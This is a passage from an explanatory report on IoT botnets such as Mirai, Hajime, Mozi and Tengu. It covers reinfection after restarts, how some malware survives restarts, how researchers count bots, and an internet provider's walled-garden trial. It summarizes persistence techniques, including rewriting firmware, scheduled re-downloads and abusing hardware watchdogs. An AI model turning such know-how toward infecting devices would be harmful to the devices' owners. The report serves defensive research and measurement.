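Çetin and colleagues nevertheless used the laboratory times to interpret their trial with internet customers. They argued that no vulnerable device with a direct connection could go 21 days without reinfection, so a restart alone could not explain a device staying clean that long. This is convincing for devices like the six in the table. The camera is a partial exception, since it was exposed, had a factory password, and still lasted at least two days. The laboratory times are also hard to reconcile with the trial itself, in which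 only 5% of one group of customers had another infection over five months. The researchers could not explain this discrepancy.

All these timings are historical, because R depends on the amount of scanning and the tests date from the years just after Mirai's source code leaked. If scanning for a given password were now a tenth of what it was, the 21 minutes would become three and a half hours. A device restarted daily would still be infected about 85% of the time, so the practical conclusion holds even if the estimate of R is far off.

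Botnets still use Telnet password guessing to infect devices. In July 2026 the security company Nozomi Networks described Tengu, a new descendant of Mirai that had reached the company's honeypots this way, according to Help Net Security's *Tengu botnet reboots Linux devices to survive removal* (2026). Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, analysed TuxBot, another recent botnet program, which has 1,496 login pairs, and judged its Telnet scanner a viable way to infect devices. Neither finding includes a reinfection time.

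### Why malware could do without persistence

Security researchers call malware persistent if it survives a restart. To do so, it needs a copy of itself, or a way to get one, that remains after the power is cut, and an instruction that makes the device run it at start-up. The device on which Çetin and colleagues found a leftover Mirai file had the copy but no instruction to run it.

Both can be hard to arrange on a cheap device. *Persistence in Linux-Based IoT Malware* (Brierley, Pont and colleagues, 2021) identifies two main obstacles. Makers often set the permanent storage to read-only, partly to guard against their own programming errors. Devices also differ so much in hardware, storage and start-up process that a method for one model may fail on another or leave it unable to start. An operator would have to adapt the method to each model, whereas guessing a password works the same way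 on all of them.

Quick reinfection made the work hardly worth doing. Even on a device that restarts every day, surviving the restart would gain botnets as a group only about 21 minutes a day. Many devices restart less often than that, so the gain would be smaller still. (How often they restart is unclear. Ullrich, unlike Sophos, thought that owners of such buggy products were used to restarting them, and that they probably did no other maintenance.)

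Several botnets compete for a device after each restart, so an operator who wins one time in ten will, in the long run, hold it for only about a tenth of the time. Persistence, the ability to survive a restart, would let that operator keep the device. The operator would gain mostly at the expense of rival botnets, and would gain more when there are more rivals. Bogdan Botezatu of the security firm Bitdefender made the related point in eWeek's *Persistent bots five ways they stay enmeshed in your network* that other IoT botnets fluctuate in size because they lack persistence.

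### How hard is it to survive a restart?

Brierley and colleagues tested four devices with publicly known flaws: a Netgear router, a D-Link camera, a Yealink desk phone, and a wireless presentation device. Working without physical access, they made changes to all four that survived a restart.

The phone and the presentation box were easy to modify because their system storage was writable or became writable with a simple command. The Netgear router and the camera needed much more work. The router's writable area held only configuration files, so nothing placed there would run at start-up. The researchers had to copy the router's whole read-only file system, alter it, rebuild it and write it back. They had to do something similar with the part of the camera's firmware that contains the core of the operating system.

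For the router and the camera, Brierley and colleagues checked that a harmless test file was still there after the restart. This does not show a program running at start-up, although anyone who can replace the system files could add one. The experiment therefore shows that persistence is feasible on quite different devices. It also supports the argument about effort, since they describe the process as slow and largely manual, and note that sending a rebuilt file system to every victim would scale badly.

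Some malware could already survive restarts by then. In May 2018, Bitdefender reported that Hide'n'Seek, a botnet that mostly infected routers and cameras, had gained this ability. Bitdefender believed it was the first IoT botnet to do so, according to Virus Bulletin's *Hide'n'Seek IoT botnet adds persistence* (2018). Brierley and colleagues add two more examples, Torii and VPNFilter. Torii, which they class as a Mirai variant, tried six methods of surviving a restart. VPNFilter infected a large number of routers and used a scheduled task to run itself every five minutes, even after a restart. In May 2018, the FBI advised owners to reboot devices in response to VPNFilter. Çetin and colleagues cite this advice as support for restarting, but if Brierley and colleagues' later description is correct, a restart alone would not have removed all of the infection.

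It is hard to say how common such attempts are. Brierley and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 10,548 Linux malware samples, of which 1,644, or "21.10%", implemented some form of persistence. But 1,644 is only 15.6% of 10,548, so the percentage must refer to a smaller set. The survey also covered Linux malware in general, and many of the methods it found would fail on a device with read-only storage.

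### Persistent botnets in 2026

In 2026, researchers described several new botnet programs with persistence features. In March, the security company Fortinet found C0XMO, a variant of Gafgyt, spreading through a flaw in DD-WRT, a replacement firmware for routers. Paganini (2026) dates the flaw to 2021 in *IoT Botnet C0XMO Adds Competitor-Killing Capability*. It affects only versions of DD-WRT before a certain revision, so an update was available that the routers' owners never installed.

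Fortinet published its analysis of C0XMO in June, and ASCII.jp published a Japanese version, *DD-WRTルーターの脆弱性を悪用 新型ボットネット「C0XMO」の感染手口とは* (2026). C0XMO copies itself to several hidden locations, schedules itself to run every 15 minutes, and adds itself to the scripts that run when a user logs in. It also kills competing malware and tries to delete the start-up entries that rivals have left behind, which is useful only if some rivals are persistent too.

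C0XMO is less certain to survive a restart on an ordinary router. It puts most of its hidden copies in temporary folders, which on small devices often exist only in working memory. A restart would erase those copies, and a scheduled task that pointed to one of them would have nothing to run. C0XMO also puts a copy in the user's home folder, if the device has one. Fortinet analyzed a version built for PC and server processors, and describes no restart test on a household device.

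Evooo1Bot, which Fortinet described on August 13, reuses Mirai's attack code and has been active since July 2026. Its operator can send a command that installs five start-up mechanisms at once, including a system service disguised as part of the Apache web server. According to ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」*, several of these contain only a short instruction to download the malware again from a server, in one case every five minutes.

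This needs very little permanent storage, and the device always gets the latest version. But the infection then depends on that server. If someone shuts it down, a restart will clear the malware from memory and the instruction will have nothing to fetch, at least until the operator regains control of the address.

Whether Evooo1Bot survives a restart also depends on the device. One of the ten flaws it exploits is the 2016 Netgear flaw that Brierley and colleagues used to enter their router. The easy way to make malware persist failed on that router because the only writable permanent storage held configuration files. Evooo1Bot's start-up entries would probably fail there for the same reason, so a restart would still clean the router.

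Evooo1Bot's operator may have more use for persistence than Mirai's creators did, because Evooo1Bot can turn a device into a proxy, which relays other people's traffic so that it seems to come from the device's owner. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fortinet's analyst considered this arguably the malware's most significant feature in practice. A proxy is worth more if the same device stays available, whereas a flood attack only needs enough bots when it starts, and it hardly matters which ones.

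Tengu makes the most use of restarts to survive removal. Many devices have a hardware watchdog, a timer that restarts the device if the software stops sending it regular signals. Tengu takes over this timer and sends the signals only while its own main process is running. If somebody kills that process, the device restarts after about 30 seconds, and Tengu's start-up entries can launch it again. Tengu also overwrites the commands for restarting and shutting down, though an owner can still unplug the device.

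The trick would backfire on a device where those start-up entries don't work, because killing the process would trigger the restart that removes the malware. The Hacker News' *Tengu Botnet Reboots Compromised Linux Devices When Defenders Kill Its Process* (2026) notes that one of Tengu's persistence routines appears unfinished or broken, and that Nozomi's analysis includes no device models or infection count.

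Unit 42 found that TuxBot's persistence works, but called the whole program only about 70% functional. ELLIO's *watchdog* (2026) describes a Mirai variant with six layers of persistence, which the company found while studying attacks on Docker, a system for running software mainly on servers. Servers usually have writable storage, so the variant might persist on a server but not on a camera. Nozomi Networks' *Tengu* reports that most Mirai variants still have few or none of these defences. Botnet developers are clearly working on persistence now, but none of these analyses measures how many household devices stay infected after a restart.

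### What changes when a restart no longer cleans

In the epidemic model, persistence lowers g, the rate at which restarts clean devices. If half of all restarts in the worked example no longer cleaned the device, the infected share would rise only from 80% to 90% of the pool. The effect on the threshold is larger in practice, because defenders would have to shrink the pool to 10% of its original size to end the epidemic, instead of 20%. Persistence could matter even more for the botnets that Griffioen found unable to sustain themselves. If infections lasted several times as long, each bot might infect enough new devices to keep the botnet going without help from servers.

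The advice to owners would also have to change, because setting a new password after a restart does not remove persistent malware. Blocking incoming connections does not cut it off either, because the bot can make an outgoing connection to its command server.

The owner then needs either a factory reset that restores every altered part of the storage or a fresh copy of the firmware. Brierley and colleagues warn that if the malware blocks both, cleaning the device may take specialist equipment, and owners may throw it away or knowingly leave it infected. Throwing it away would remove it from the pool of vulnerable devices.

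Manufacturers could prevent much of this by having the device check its software's signatures every time it starts. Checking them only when an update arrives is not enough, because malware with full access can bypass the update process and write directly to storage. Brierley and colleagues recommend a chain of checks that begins in unalterable memory, with each stage verifying the next. A device with altered software would then fail to start, which would keep the malware from running but leave the owner without a working device.

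## Internet-wide measurements of infected devices

In the laboratory tests, researchers owned the device and knew when it restarted. For devices in other people's homes, they usually have only the traffic that infected devices send. They use this traffic to try to work out how many devices a botnet holds, how long each infection lasts, and whether the same devices are reinfected after a restart. They can count bots fairly well, but have much more trouble telling whether a newly infected device was infected before.

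### Recognizing Mirai

A network telescope records all kinds of unwanted traffic, so researchers need a way to pick out Mirai. Every request to open a TCP connection contains a sequence number, which is normally a random 32-bit number. Mirai scans without keeping track of its requests and, as a side effect, sets this number to the target's IP address. Other programs match this pattern by accident about once in 4.3 billion packets. Antonakakis and colleagues expected about 86 accidental matches in their data but found 116.2 billion matching packets. Before the outbreak, only three IP addresses in the data had sent any.

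Operators who copied Mirai's code mostly left this part unchanged, so the same test also finds Mirai's descendants. Griffioen found the pattern in traffic from 87% of the addresses that scanned for Telnet or tried to log in over it in early 2018.

Antonakakis and colleagues counted a bot if it seemed to be scanning the internet at five packets per second or more, and dropped it after 20 minutes without a packet. Their telescope covered about one internet address in 900, so even a bot scanning at the minimum rate would reach it about every three minutes. A 20-minute gap therefore almost certainly means that the bot has stopped scanning or that its provider is blocking outgoing scans, in which case the malware may still be there.

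### Why addresses are a poor way to count devices

These counts can be too high because many providers give home customers a new IP address from time to time, so one infected camera may be counted several times. They can also be too low because providers put many customers behind a single public address, which hides how many infected cameras share it.

Researchers can measure both effects in Hajime, which has no command server. Its bots find one another through the public directory that BitTorrent file-sharing programs use, and each bot creates a cryptographic key when it starts. Herwig and colleagues connected to the bots and collected their keys to compare the number of bots with the number of addresses. They found large differences between countries for March 8 to 18, 2018.

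| Country | Hajime keys | Addresses | Keys per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 765,729 | 1,024,643 | 0.75 |
| Iran | 26,142 | 25,937 | 1.01 |
| China | 55,845 | 15,166 | 3.68 |
| Mexico | 20,621 | 3,131 | 6.59 |
| South Korea | 39,368 | 1,948 | 20.21 |

Counting addresses over those ten days would overstate Brazil's bots by a third and understate South Korea's by a factor of 20. The error is much smaller over short periods, because few devices change address within minutes. Herwig and colleagues found an average of 42,042 bots and 35,261 addresses per 20-minute period on May 31, 2018. Antonakakis and colleagues counted the addresses scanning at the start of each hour, so their totals are probably somewhat low, if anything.

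Griffioen found another way to recognize Mirai bots, using the flaw in Mirai's random number generator. Mirai starts the generator with the current time and a few other values that are easy to guess, then uses it to choose targets. A computer can find these starting values from a few scan packets in about a tenth of a second. The values show when the malware started and stay the same until the infection ends, so researchers can follow one infection from address to address, or separate several infections behind one address. But when a bot reinfects the device after a restart, the malware picks new starting values, so researchers can't use them to link the new infection to the earlier one.

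### Mirai lost two thirds of its bots in five months

Mirai held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 bots in September 2016 and peaked at about 600,000 in November. By the end of February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues counted about 100,000. This decline is hard to explain if bots reinfect every exposed device within minutes or hours and the pool of vulnerable devices never runs out.

People throwing out old devices cannot explain the fall in Mirai bots. If devices last five years on average, only about 8% would go out of use in five months. Rival malware explains part of the fall at most. A device that Hajime controls is not counted as a Mirai bot, but Hajime had only about 40,000 bots a year later, about a sixth of the number Mirai lost.

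The losses were concentrated in certain networks. Between September 21 and the end of February, Telefónica Colombia lost 38,589 bots, or 98.5% of its total. Vietnam's VNPT lost 90.2% and Claro 80.2%. These three networks account for 30% of all the losses. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that some providers took action against Mirai, which would explain the concentration, but they do not know what the providers did. The telescope data do not show whether a provider cleaned its customers' devices, blocked the incoming attacks, or only blocked the outgoing scans.

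Infections in particular networks also rose and fell with the November peak. The peak followed the attack that hit Deutsche Telekom, which exploited a flaw in routers' remote management. European providers such as Eircom and TalkTalk suddenly appeared among the most infected networks but had dropped back by December 10, which Antonakakis and colleagues attribute to prompt patching. After that, most of the bots were again in South America and Southeast Asia.

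The pool of devices that Mirai could use shrank quickly where providers could update devices or probably filtered traffic, but it lasted elsewhere. Few networks gained bots over the five months, and their gains totaled 10,500, compared with losses of 232,698. This rules out the strongest version of the claim that the supply never runs out, but it is unclear whether the remaining 100,000 would have kept falling.

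### Hajime's steady size and rapid turnover

From January to late March 2018, Hajime had about 40,000 bots at any time. New keys kept appearing at an almost constant rate, and Herwig and colleagues had collected 10.5 million of them by the end of May, whereas a stable set of infected devices would have produced about 40,000 in total.

Herwig and colleagues interpreted this turnover, in which the median bot lifetime was about five hours, as a sign that owners often restart their devices and that bots then reinfect them. They tested this using earlier research, which found that home routers restart about once a day in developing countries but about once a month in developed ones. If restarts ended most infections, bots in the United States should have lasted much longer than bots in India or Brazil, but they generally had shorter lifetimes. The researchers concluded that something else may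 be influencing the turnover.

Part of the problem is that a key identifies a running copy of the malware, not a device. Hajime creates a new key whenever its main program starts, including after an update. On March 26, 2018, some weeks before Bitdefender reported the same ability in Hide'n'Seek, Hajime's operator released an update that let it relaunch itself after a device restarted, on one family of processors. A bot that survived a restart would still have been counted as one death and one birth. The median lifetime rose from 5.6 hours before this update to 6.9 hours afterwards, but Hajime had also just infected many MikroTik routers, so the increase cannot be attributed to the update.

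The totals also give a rough average lifetime for a key. Collecting 10.5 million keys in 126 days means about 84,000 new keys per day. If 40,000 to 60,000 bots were online at a time, a key lasted 11 to 17 hours on average. Using this lifetime instead of seven hours in the worked example of the epidemic model would raise the infected share from 80% to between 86% and 90%.

Hajime's growth in May 2018 shows how quickly a botnet can infect devices that its earlier exploits could not reach. On May 8, ten days after researchers published a flaw in a type of fibre-optic router, Hajime began to exploit it. Within 31 hours, the botnet reached its highest count of 95,746 bots. By the end of the month it was back to about 42,000. Herwig and colleagues do not explain the decline, but it shows that a new exploit may enlarge a botnet for only a few weeks.

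### Rivals on the same devices

Hajime and Mirai both used the flaw in routers' remote management. When they attacked a router without the flaw, it often treated part of the attack as the name of a time server and tried to look it up. No such name exists, so some of these requests reached one of the root servers, the top level of the internet's system for finding names. Herwig and colleagues counted 125 million of these requests there between November 2016 and April 2018. Hajime caused 96.6% of them and Mirai 3.3%, although Mirai had started using the flaw a month earlier.

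This count also shows how much a single flaw can distort the apparent distribution of bots by country. Iran had 29% of the Hajime addresses in these traces and Brazil 5%. When Herwig and colleagues counted keys across the whole botnet in 2018, Brazil had more than half of them. The two counts cover different periods, which may explain some of the gap, but a decoy that imitates only one kind of device would give a poor idea of where the bots are.

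Griffioen studied competition within the Mirai family between January and March 2018. When a Mirai bot tries to log in, it sends a short text that usually contains the name of its variant. His honeypots recorded 39 variants on 203,920 addresses. The largest, MIORI, appeared on 75,249 of those addresses, and bots still using the name MIRAI appeared on 62,235. The variants' shares changed a lot from week to week.

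Griffioen found that 88.5% of new infections were on systems that a bot had infected before, so the botnets were mostly competing for the same devices. This is the most direct evidence from the open internet that reinfection is common. Since every infection gets new starting values, he probably had to recognize a returning system by its IP address. If so, he would have missed devices that had moved to a new address and counted some devices that shared an address as one.

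Bots infected 27,182 devices on an average day, so the remaining 11.5% amounts to more than 3,000 systems a day with no earlier infection in his data. Some of these must have been old devices with new addresses, but unless addresses changed very often, the infections cannot all have come from a fixed group of devices passing from one botnet to another.

A rival variant usually gets the chance to infect a device when the device restarts. In one of Griffioen's examples, a device restarted repeatedly, and the same variant usually reinfected it, but sometimes another variant infected it first. A rival can also take over some devices without a restart, because they offer a second way to log in that Mirai does not close.

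In his data, systems were reinfected after an average of 1 day and 9 hours, compared with 21 minutes for the six laboratory devices that bots reinfected. Routers stayed infected for only 12 hours on average. If both averages applied to the same router, it would be infected about 27% of the time, rather than the 95% or more that the laboratory times imply.

The true share is probably higher than 27%. The standard deviation of the reinfection time was more than four days, so a few very long gaps raised the average. Some of those gaps presumably include time when the device was off or unreachable, whereas the laboratory devices were always on and fully exposed. Even so, Griffioen's result is a reason not to apply "within minutes" to every vulnerable device in a home.

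#### How large was Mirai in 2018?

Griffioen added up 203,920 addresses over about six weeks, while Antonakakis and colleagues counted 200,000 to 300,000 bots active at the same moment in 2016. Griffioen notes that the totals are similar, but they are not directly comparable. With 27,182 new infections a day, Mirai could have had 200,000 bots at once only if the average infection lasted more than seven days. If infections on all devices typically lasted 12 hours, about 14,000 devices were infected at a time. The Mirai family had therefore probably shrunk much more since 2016 than the totals suggest.

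Griffioen estimated Mirai's basic reproduction number at 1.0033, which he considers barely enough for Mirai to sustain itself. But he measured it when new infections and clean-ups were almost in balance. In that state every bot replaces itself about once, even if it could infect five devices in a pool of uninfected ones. We would therefore expect a value close to one whether or not Mirai needs servers.

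The sudden jumps in his data are better evidence that the infections came from servers. Some variants took over many devices within hours and then faded. This looks more like an operator working through a list of known vulnerable devices than thousands of bots scanning at random, which should produce a fairly steady stream of new infections.

### Mozi without an operator

Mirai has survived since 2016. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, cites work by Affinito and colleagues that followed the evolution of Mirai's variants over six years. Censys, citing the internet company Cloudflare, reports that Mirai-based traffic was the third most common type of network-layer DDoS attack in the first quarter of 2025. This survival doesn't show that vulnerable devices could keep a botnet going on their own, because people have run Mirai botnets all this time, adding exploits and seeding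 infections.

Mozi appeared in September 2019 and spread by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in routers and video recorders. Like Hajime, it passes commands from bot to bot through BitTorrent's distributed hash table, so it doesn't need a command server. It doesn't need a loader either, because each bot stores the malware file and sends it to the devices it infects.

In late 2023, somebody sent the bots an update that replaced Mozi with a program that stopped it and then did nothing more on the network. Nobody has established who was responsible, and Mohammed and colleagues name Mozi's creators and the Chinese authorities as the possibilities. They started measuring in March 2025 and used three main methods:

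- A crawler asked bots for their lists of other bots every five minutes for about four months.
- About 2,300 addresses answered incoming connections and recorded the attempted infection, for ten months.
- A larger passive telescope recorded scans over the same ten months.

They found an average of 12,501 hosts infected with Mozi per day. All five versions of the malware they identified were already in circulation, and no new versions or commands appeared. The two most common sets of instructions still directed bots to report to a web address that seemed to be offline. The newest flaw that Mozi exploited dated from 2022 and accounted for about a fifth of the attempts they counted. Most of the other flaws dated from 2014 to 2019.

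Almost all of the hosts were also scanning for new victims. The crawler found 172,706 hosts that had never contacted the 2,300 answering addresses, but 96.5% of them had sent packets to the passive telescope. This makes it unlikely that many were researchers' computers posing as bots. Some packets may not have come from Mozi, because other infected devices may have shared the same addresses.

The small number of answering addresses is enough to explain why they missed so many bots. A bot scanning at random at five packets per second would reach one of the 2,300 addresses only about once every four days, and most Mozi infections did not last that long.

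#### A small botnet with a large turnover

The daily average somewhat overstates Mozi's size at any one moment. Each infection has its own node ID, which stays the same even if the address changes. Mohammed and colleagues found about 350,000 IDs in about 110 days, with a mean lifetime of 48.82 hours, which implies roughly 6,500 infections at a time. The difference matters when comparing botnets because each study counted over a different period.

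| Botnet and date | Count | Period covered by each count |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai, September 2016 | 200,000–300,000 | Start of each hour |
| Mirai, late November 2016 | About 600,000 | Start of each hour |
| Mirai, end of February 2017 | About 100,000 | Start of each hour |
| Mirai family, early 2018 | 203,920 | About six weeks |
| Hajime, before late March 2018 | About 40,000 | 20 minutes |
| Hajime, May 2018 | 95,746 at most | 20 minutes |
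| Mozi, 2025 | 12,501 on average | One day |

Half of the recorded Mozi infections ended within 10.44 hours. If every infection had the same chance of ending each hour, the mean would be about 15 hours. The actual mean was more than three times as long, so a minority of very long infections accounts for much of the total infected time. These figures may be too high for a typical bot. Mohammed and colleagues describe them as lifetimes of nodes that the answering addresses recorded. There were few such addresses, so they were more likely to record bots that lived long or scanned a lot.

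#### Did Mozi collapse in 2023?

Mohammed and colleagues conclude that Mozi is still active, although the security firm ESET announced in 2023 that a kill switch had taken it down and many others described the takedown as complete. They point out that their bot count is close to those of earlier studies, which found 10,000 to 20,000 bots in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022.

Both accounts can be true, because Mohammed and colleagues have no counts from the months around the shutdown, and Mozi could have collapsed and grown back before they started. If the update removed 99% of the bots, the remaining 1% would need fewer than seven doublings to restore the botnet. Even at one doubling a month, it would have recovered well before March 2025. For that to happen, most of the devices would have had to become vulnerable again, for instance because a restart removed the program that had replaced Mozi.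 Alternatively, the update may never have reached many of the bots, in which case the collapse was smaller than it appeared.

The 2025 count shows that the shutdown had no lasting effect on most of the pool. Whoever sent the update could end infections but not remove the flaws from the devices.

#### Can it sustain itself?

If nobody is seeding new infections, each Mozi bot must infect at least one other device on average before it disappears, or the botnet shrinks. Bots last two days on average, so about 250 generations passed between the shutdown and March 2025. If each bot had infected only 0.99 others on average, about 8% of the botnet would have been left by then.

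There is little sign that anyone is still seeding Mozi with the old malware. Mohammed and colleagues saw victims directed to 165,989 different addresses to download Mozi, as they would expect if each bot supplied the file itself. An active botnet they studied for comparison used only seven download servers.

This seems to contradict Griffioen's conclusion that Mirai and its variants would die out without servers. Unlike them, Mozi's bots carry the file with them and try many flaws as well as passwords, which could explain the difference. Griffioen's reproduction number, measured in a steady state, may also have underestimated Mirai's ability to spread. In either case, not all IoT botnets need servers to survive.

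### The 83 nodes that never left

To exchange commands, each Mozi bot keeps a list of up to 128 other bots. A bot stays on a list as long as it answers, so one that remains online for weeks gets onto more and more lists. Mohammed and colleagues call the most widely listed bots supernodes. They identified 710 that other bots had listed more than 5,000 times, and 96.87% of all nodes had listed at least one of them.

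Of these supernodes, 83 remained active for the crawler's entire four months, and 71% of the other nodes had listed at least one of them. These 83 made up about 1% of the Mozi bots active at any given moment, but only 0.02% of all the IDs, because most IDs lasted a few hours.

A device that runs the same infection for four months probably did not restart in that time. Unlike a device that is quickly reinfected, it stays infected without another bot having to find it. Such devices resemble the reservoir of rarely restarted devices in the epidemic model. There are only 83 of them, but seven doublings would turn 83 bots into more than 10,000.

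Mohammed and colleagues could not identify what kind of devices these were. They looked up the longest-lived 1% of all nodes, about 3,000, in Censys's scans of the internet. The most common service was the BitTorrent directory protocol, which Mozi itself uses to communicate, so it does not help identify the device. Some of the 83 might be monitoring computers run by other researchers, since these also stay online and answer every request. Monitoring computers probably don't make up much of the botnet as a whole, because nearly all hosts scan, but 83 of them could easily be among the 6,065 hosts that never reached the passive telescope.

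One proposal is to break up the network by removing the supernodes or filling the bots' lists with false entries. This could stop an operator from regaining control, which is a concern because the bots still follow their old instructions. It would probably do less to stop the infections. Each bot scans for victims and sends them the malware file itself, so it could keep infecting devices even if it lost contact with every other bot.

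### Old devices or new ones?

Mohammed and colleagues expected Mozi to shrink as owners patched or disconnected old devices. The number of bots stayed fairly stable, so they infer that the number of vulnerable devices is also stable. They suggest this could be due to a lack of patching or a continuous supply of new vulnerable devices, but they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

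The data do not rule out a slow decline. If no vulnerable devices had been added since the study began and the average device lasted five years, the pool would have shrunk by only about 6% during the four months of crawling, which would be hard to notice among the daily fluctuations. Over ten months it would have shrunk by about 15%. A clean series of counts might show this, but the counts for Brazil and Pakistan moved sharply in the same period, and changes in address sharing may have affected Brazil's.

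The bot count fell by about a quarter in three years, from 17,000 in 2022 to 12,501 in 2025. This would happen if existing devices lasted about ten years on average and no new ones were added. It would also happen if devices lasted five years and new ones replaced roughly half of those lost. Different researchers produced the two counts with different methods, so the decline itself is uncertain.

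The crawler found at least 172,706 addresses, with at most about two IDs per address on average. If the same 6,500 devices had produced all 350,000 infections from fixed addresses, each device would have been infected more than 50 times in 110 days, leaving dozens of IDs at each address.

Mozi was therefore not reinfecting a small set of devices at fixed addresses, but it could have been reinfecting the same devices as their addresses changed. Many providers give a home router a new address when it restarts. The restart also ends the infection, so a router that is infected again has a new ID and a new address and can't be distinguished from one infected for the first time.

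Researchers cannot separate the two explanations by counting bots, however long the count runs. They would need an identifier that survives a restart, such as a serial number or a certificate that the device sends to anyone who connects. They could also restrict the analysis to networks where addresses rarely change, and check whether the addresses infected in spring were still infected in autumn.

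#### The rise in Pakistan

Around September 3, 2025, the number of infected sources in Pakistan began to rise. In the network of one provider, Cyber Internet Services, it went from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suggest that somebody had connected older or end-of-life devices, which Mozi then infected. The malware had not changed, so a new exploit could not explain the rise.

The rise was concentrated in very few networks. The total across the six most infected Pakistani networks before and after the rise grew from 2,658 to 3,538 sources, so Cyber Internet Services gained more than the country's whole net increase. A second network went from at most two sources to 209, while two of the largest networks declined slightly. If ordinary households had been buying or reviving old routers, the increase would probably have been more gradual and affected more providers.

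A change at the provider could better explain the jump. The provider might have handed out a batch of old routers, which would fit the suggestion by Mohammed and colleagues, or it might have removed a filter, exposing routers that customers had owned for years. Either change would enlarge the pool of vulnerable devices, but only the first would add devices to the network.

A third possibility is that the infections already existed and only the addresses changed. If a provider gives separate addresses to customers who had shared one, one visible source can become many. Mohammed and colleagues reject this explanation because the ratio of IDs to addresses remained stable. However, the ratios they plot end in mid-July, about seven weeks before the rise began, so those data cannot rule it out.

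Other evidence does suggest that the infections were new. After the rise, attacks on one Netgear model dominated the traffic from the affected networks, and one of the five versions of Mozi became much more common there. If the infected devices had only changed addresses, the mix of attacks and versions would have stayed the same. The attacks show which devices the bots targeted, not which devices they ran on, but a bot that mainly exploits one flaw has probably spread through it. Mozi therefore seems to have infected about a thousand devices in this network that it could not reach before, although all the flaws it used were at least three years old.

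## Trials with internet customers whose devices were infected

An internet provider's records link each address to a customer, so the provider can recognize a household after its address changes, unlike researchers who see only addresses. Çetin and colleagues, who also ran the laboratory test on seven devices, used a European provider's records to follow customers with Mirai-infected devices. Their results are the strongest evidence against the idea that bots endlessly reinfect the same devices.

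### A randomized trial of walled gardens

The provider had several million customers and already used a walled garden for infected computers. A walled garden is a restricted connection that the provider puts a customer on until somebody deals with the infection. These customers could reach only 41 approved web domains, including antivirus tools, webmail and online banking, and any other page led to a notice about the infection. Most could leave by filling in a form about the steps they had taken, but the provider could not check whether those steps had worked. It released everyone after 30 days.

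Between November 2017 and April 2018, Çetin and colleagues selected customers from the daily reports of Shadowserver, a non-profit that alerts network operators to infected machines. They randomly assigned the customers to three groups. The provider put 40 in the walled garden, sent 40 only an email, and told 43 nothing for two weeks. The provider didn't know which device was infected, so it could not name the device in the notice. It asked customers to look for connected devices such as cameras and recorders, change those devices' passwords, restart them, reset the router, and set a new router password.

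The researchers counted a customer as clean after 14 days only if a set of honeypots, a network telescope of about 300,000 addresses and Shadowserver all showed no infection for another 21 days. They applied the same test to three groups outside the randomized trial.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walled garden | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
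| Not told | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Earlier walled garden group, June–October 2017 | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Provider's cheaper brand, not told | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, not told | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

The email had no measurable effect. When the researchers later interviewed 16 of the customers who had been sent it, only eight remembered receiving it. The walled garden helped. After two weeks, 3 of 40 customers placed in it were still infected, compared with 11 of 43 who had not been told of the infection. Because the groups were so small, the true benefit could be anywhere from about 3 to 33 percentage points.

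The infection times are harder to compare because a device in the walled garden can't scan the internet, so it disappears from the data whether or not it is clean. The extra 21 days of monitoring would reveal most devices wrongly counted as clean, but a device that stayed in the walled garden for the full 30 days would have been visible for only five of the 35 days.

Walled gardens are also expensive to run. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, compared with 3 of the 40 who got only an email. Some quarantined customers who ran small businesses from home could not work. Çetin and colleagues note that few providers have a walled garden and that the financial incentive to build one is weak. Even this provider missed many infections because it acted only on Shadowserver's reports, which on a typical day covered about a tenth of the infected addresses that the telescope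 detected.

### Clean-up without a warning

Three quarters of the customers who were not told about their infection were clean after two weeks. Restarting or unplugging the devices can explain this, since the malware did not survive a loss of power. About 37% of the infections in this group appeared in the telescope data only once or twice and were gone within an hour. A bot scanning at five packets per second would reach this telescope about every 48 minutes, so we would expect to see an infection lasting about an hour once or twice.

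Business customers cleaned up more slowly. The paper's table and abstract give 58% clean after 14 days. The text gives 55%, a difference of two customers, but 58% is probably right because it appears in both other places. Çetin and colleagues suggest that businesses restart their devices less often because they need them to keep running. The businesses also had more routers, security cameras and video-conferencing equipment, and they may have had more need for remote access to their devices, which would keep them exposed.

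The type of device may matter in homes too. About half of the cameras and video recorders were still infected after 14 days, compared with a fifth of the routers and storage units. But the researchers could identify only 36% of the infected devices, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Five reinfections in five months

To measure reinfection over a longer period, Çetin and colleagues went back to the 97 customers the provider had quarantined between June and October 2017. In the five months after the initial 35 days of tracking, only five (5%) showed any sign of infection. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be about 2% to 12%, which is still low.

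The researchers describe this as 5% of the customers who had cleaned up, but the 97 also include about a dozen who were still infected after two weeks. At least seven of that dozen must therefore also have disappeared from the data later.

In the laboratory, bots reinfected exposed devices after 21 minutes on average. Only five of the 97 customers were infected again in five months, which implies an average reinfection time of nearly eight years if all of them faced the same constant risk. Even at Griffioen's worldwide average of 33 hours, fewer than one exposed device in a million would stay clean for 21 days. Most of these customers' devices must therefore have stopped being exposed, or stopped accepting the login or exploit that had let the bots in.

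This result and Griffioen's finding that 88.5% of new Mirai infections were on previously infected systems can both be true, because he counted infections while Çetin and colleagues counted customers. A small group of permanently exposed devices can produce most of the reinfections. Suppose that over six weeks, 95 out of 100 devices are infected once and the other five are infected every day. Two thirds of all infections would then be on previously infected devices, although only 5% of the devices were ever reinfected. Griffioen's average of 33 hours also leaves out devices that were never reinfected, so it cannot be the typical wait for all infected devices.

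### Possible explanations

Çetin and colleagues call the low reinfection rate a mystery. They could rule out changing IP addresses as the explanation because the provider's logs showed which addresses each customer had used. Few customers changed address anyway, since the 343 in the study had only 349 addresses between them.

Missed detections are also unlikely to explain much. If a bot infected a device for only ten minutes a day, it would scan for three and a half hours over 21 days, and the telescope would detect at least one packet about 99% of the time. The telescope would miss a device if something blocked its outgoing scans, or if it carried malware that didn't scan in Mirai's distinctive way. The researchers could not fully exclude rival malware, but they thought it unlikely because Mirai itself was still active and none of the clean customers reappeared in the Shadowserver or honeypot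 data.

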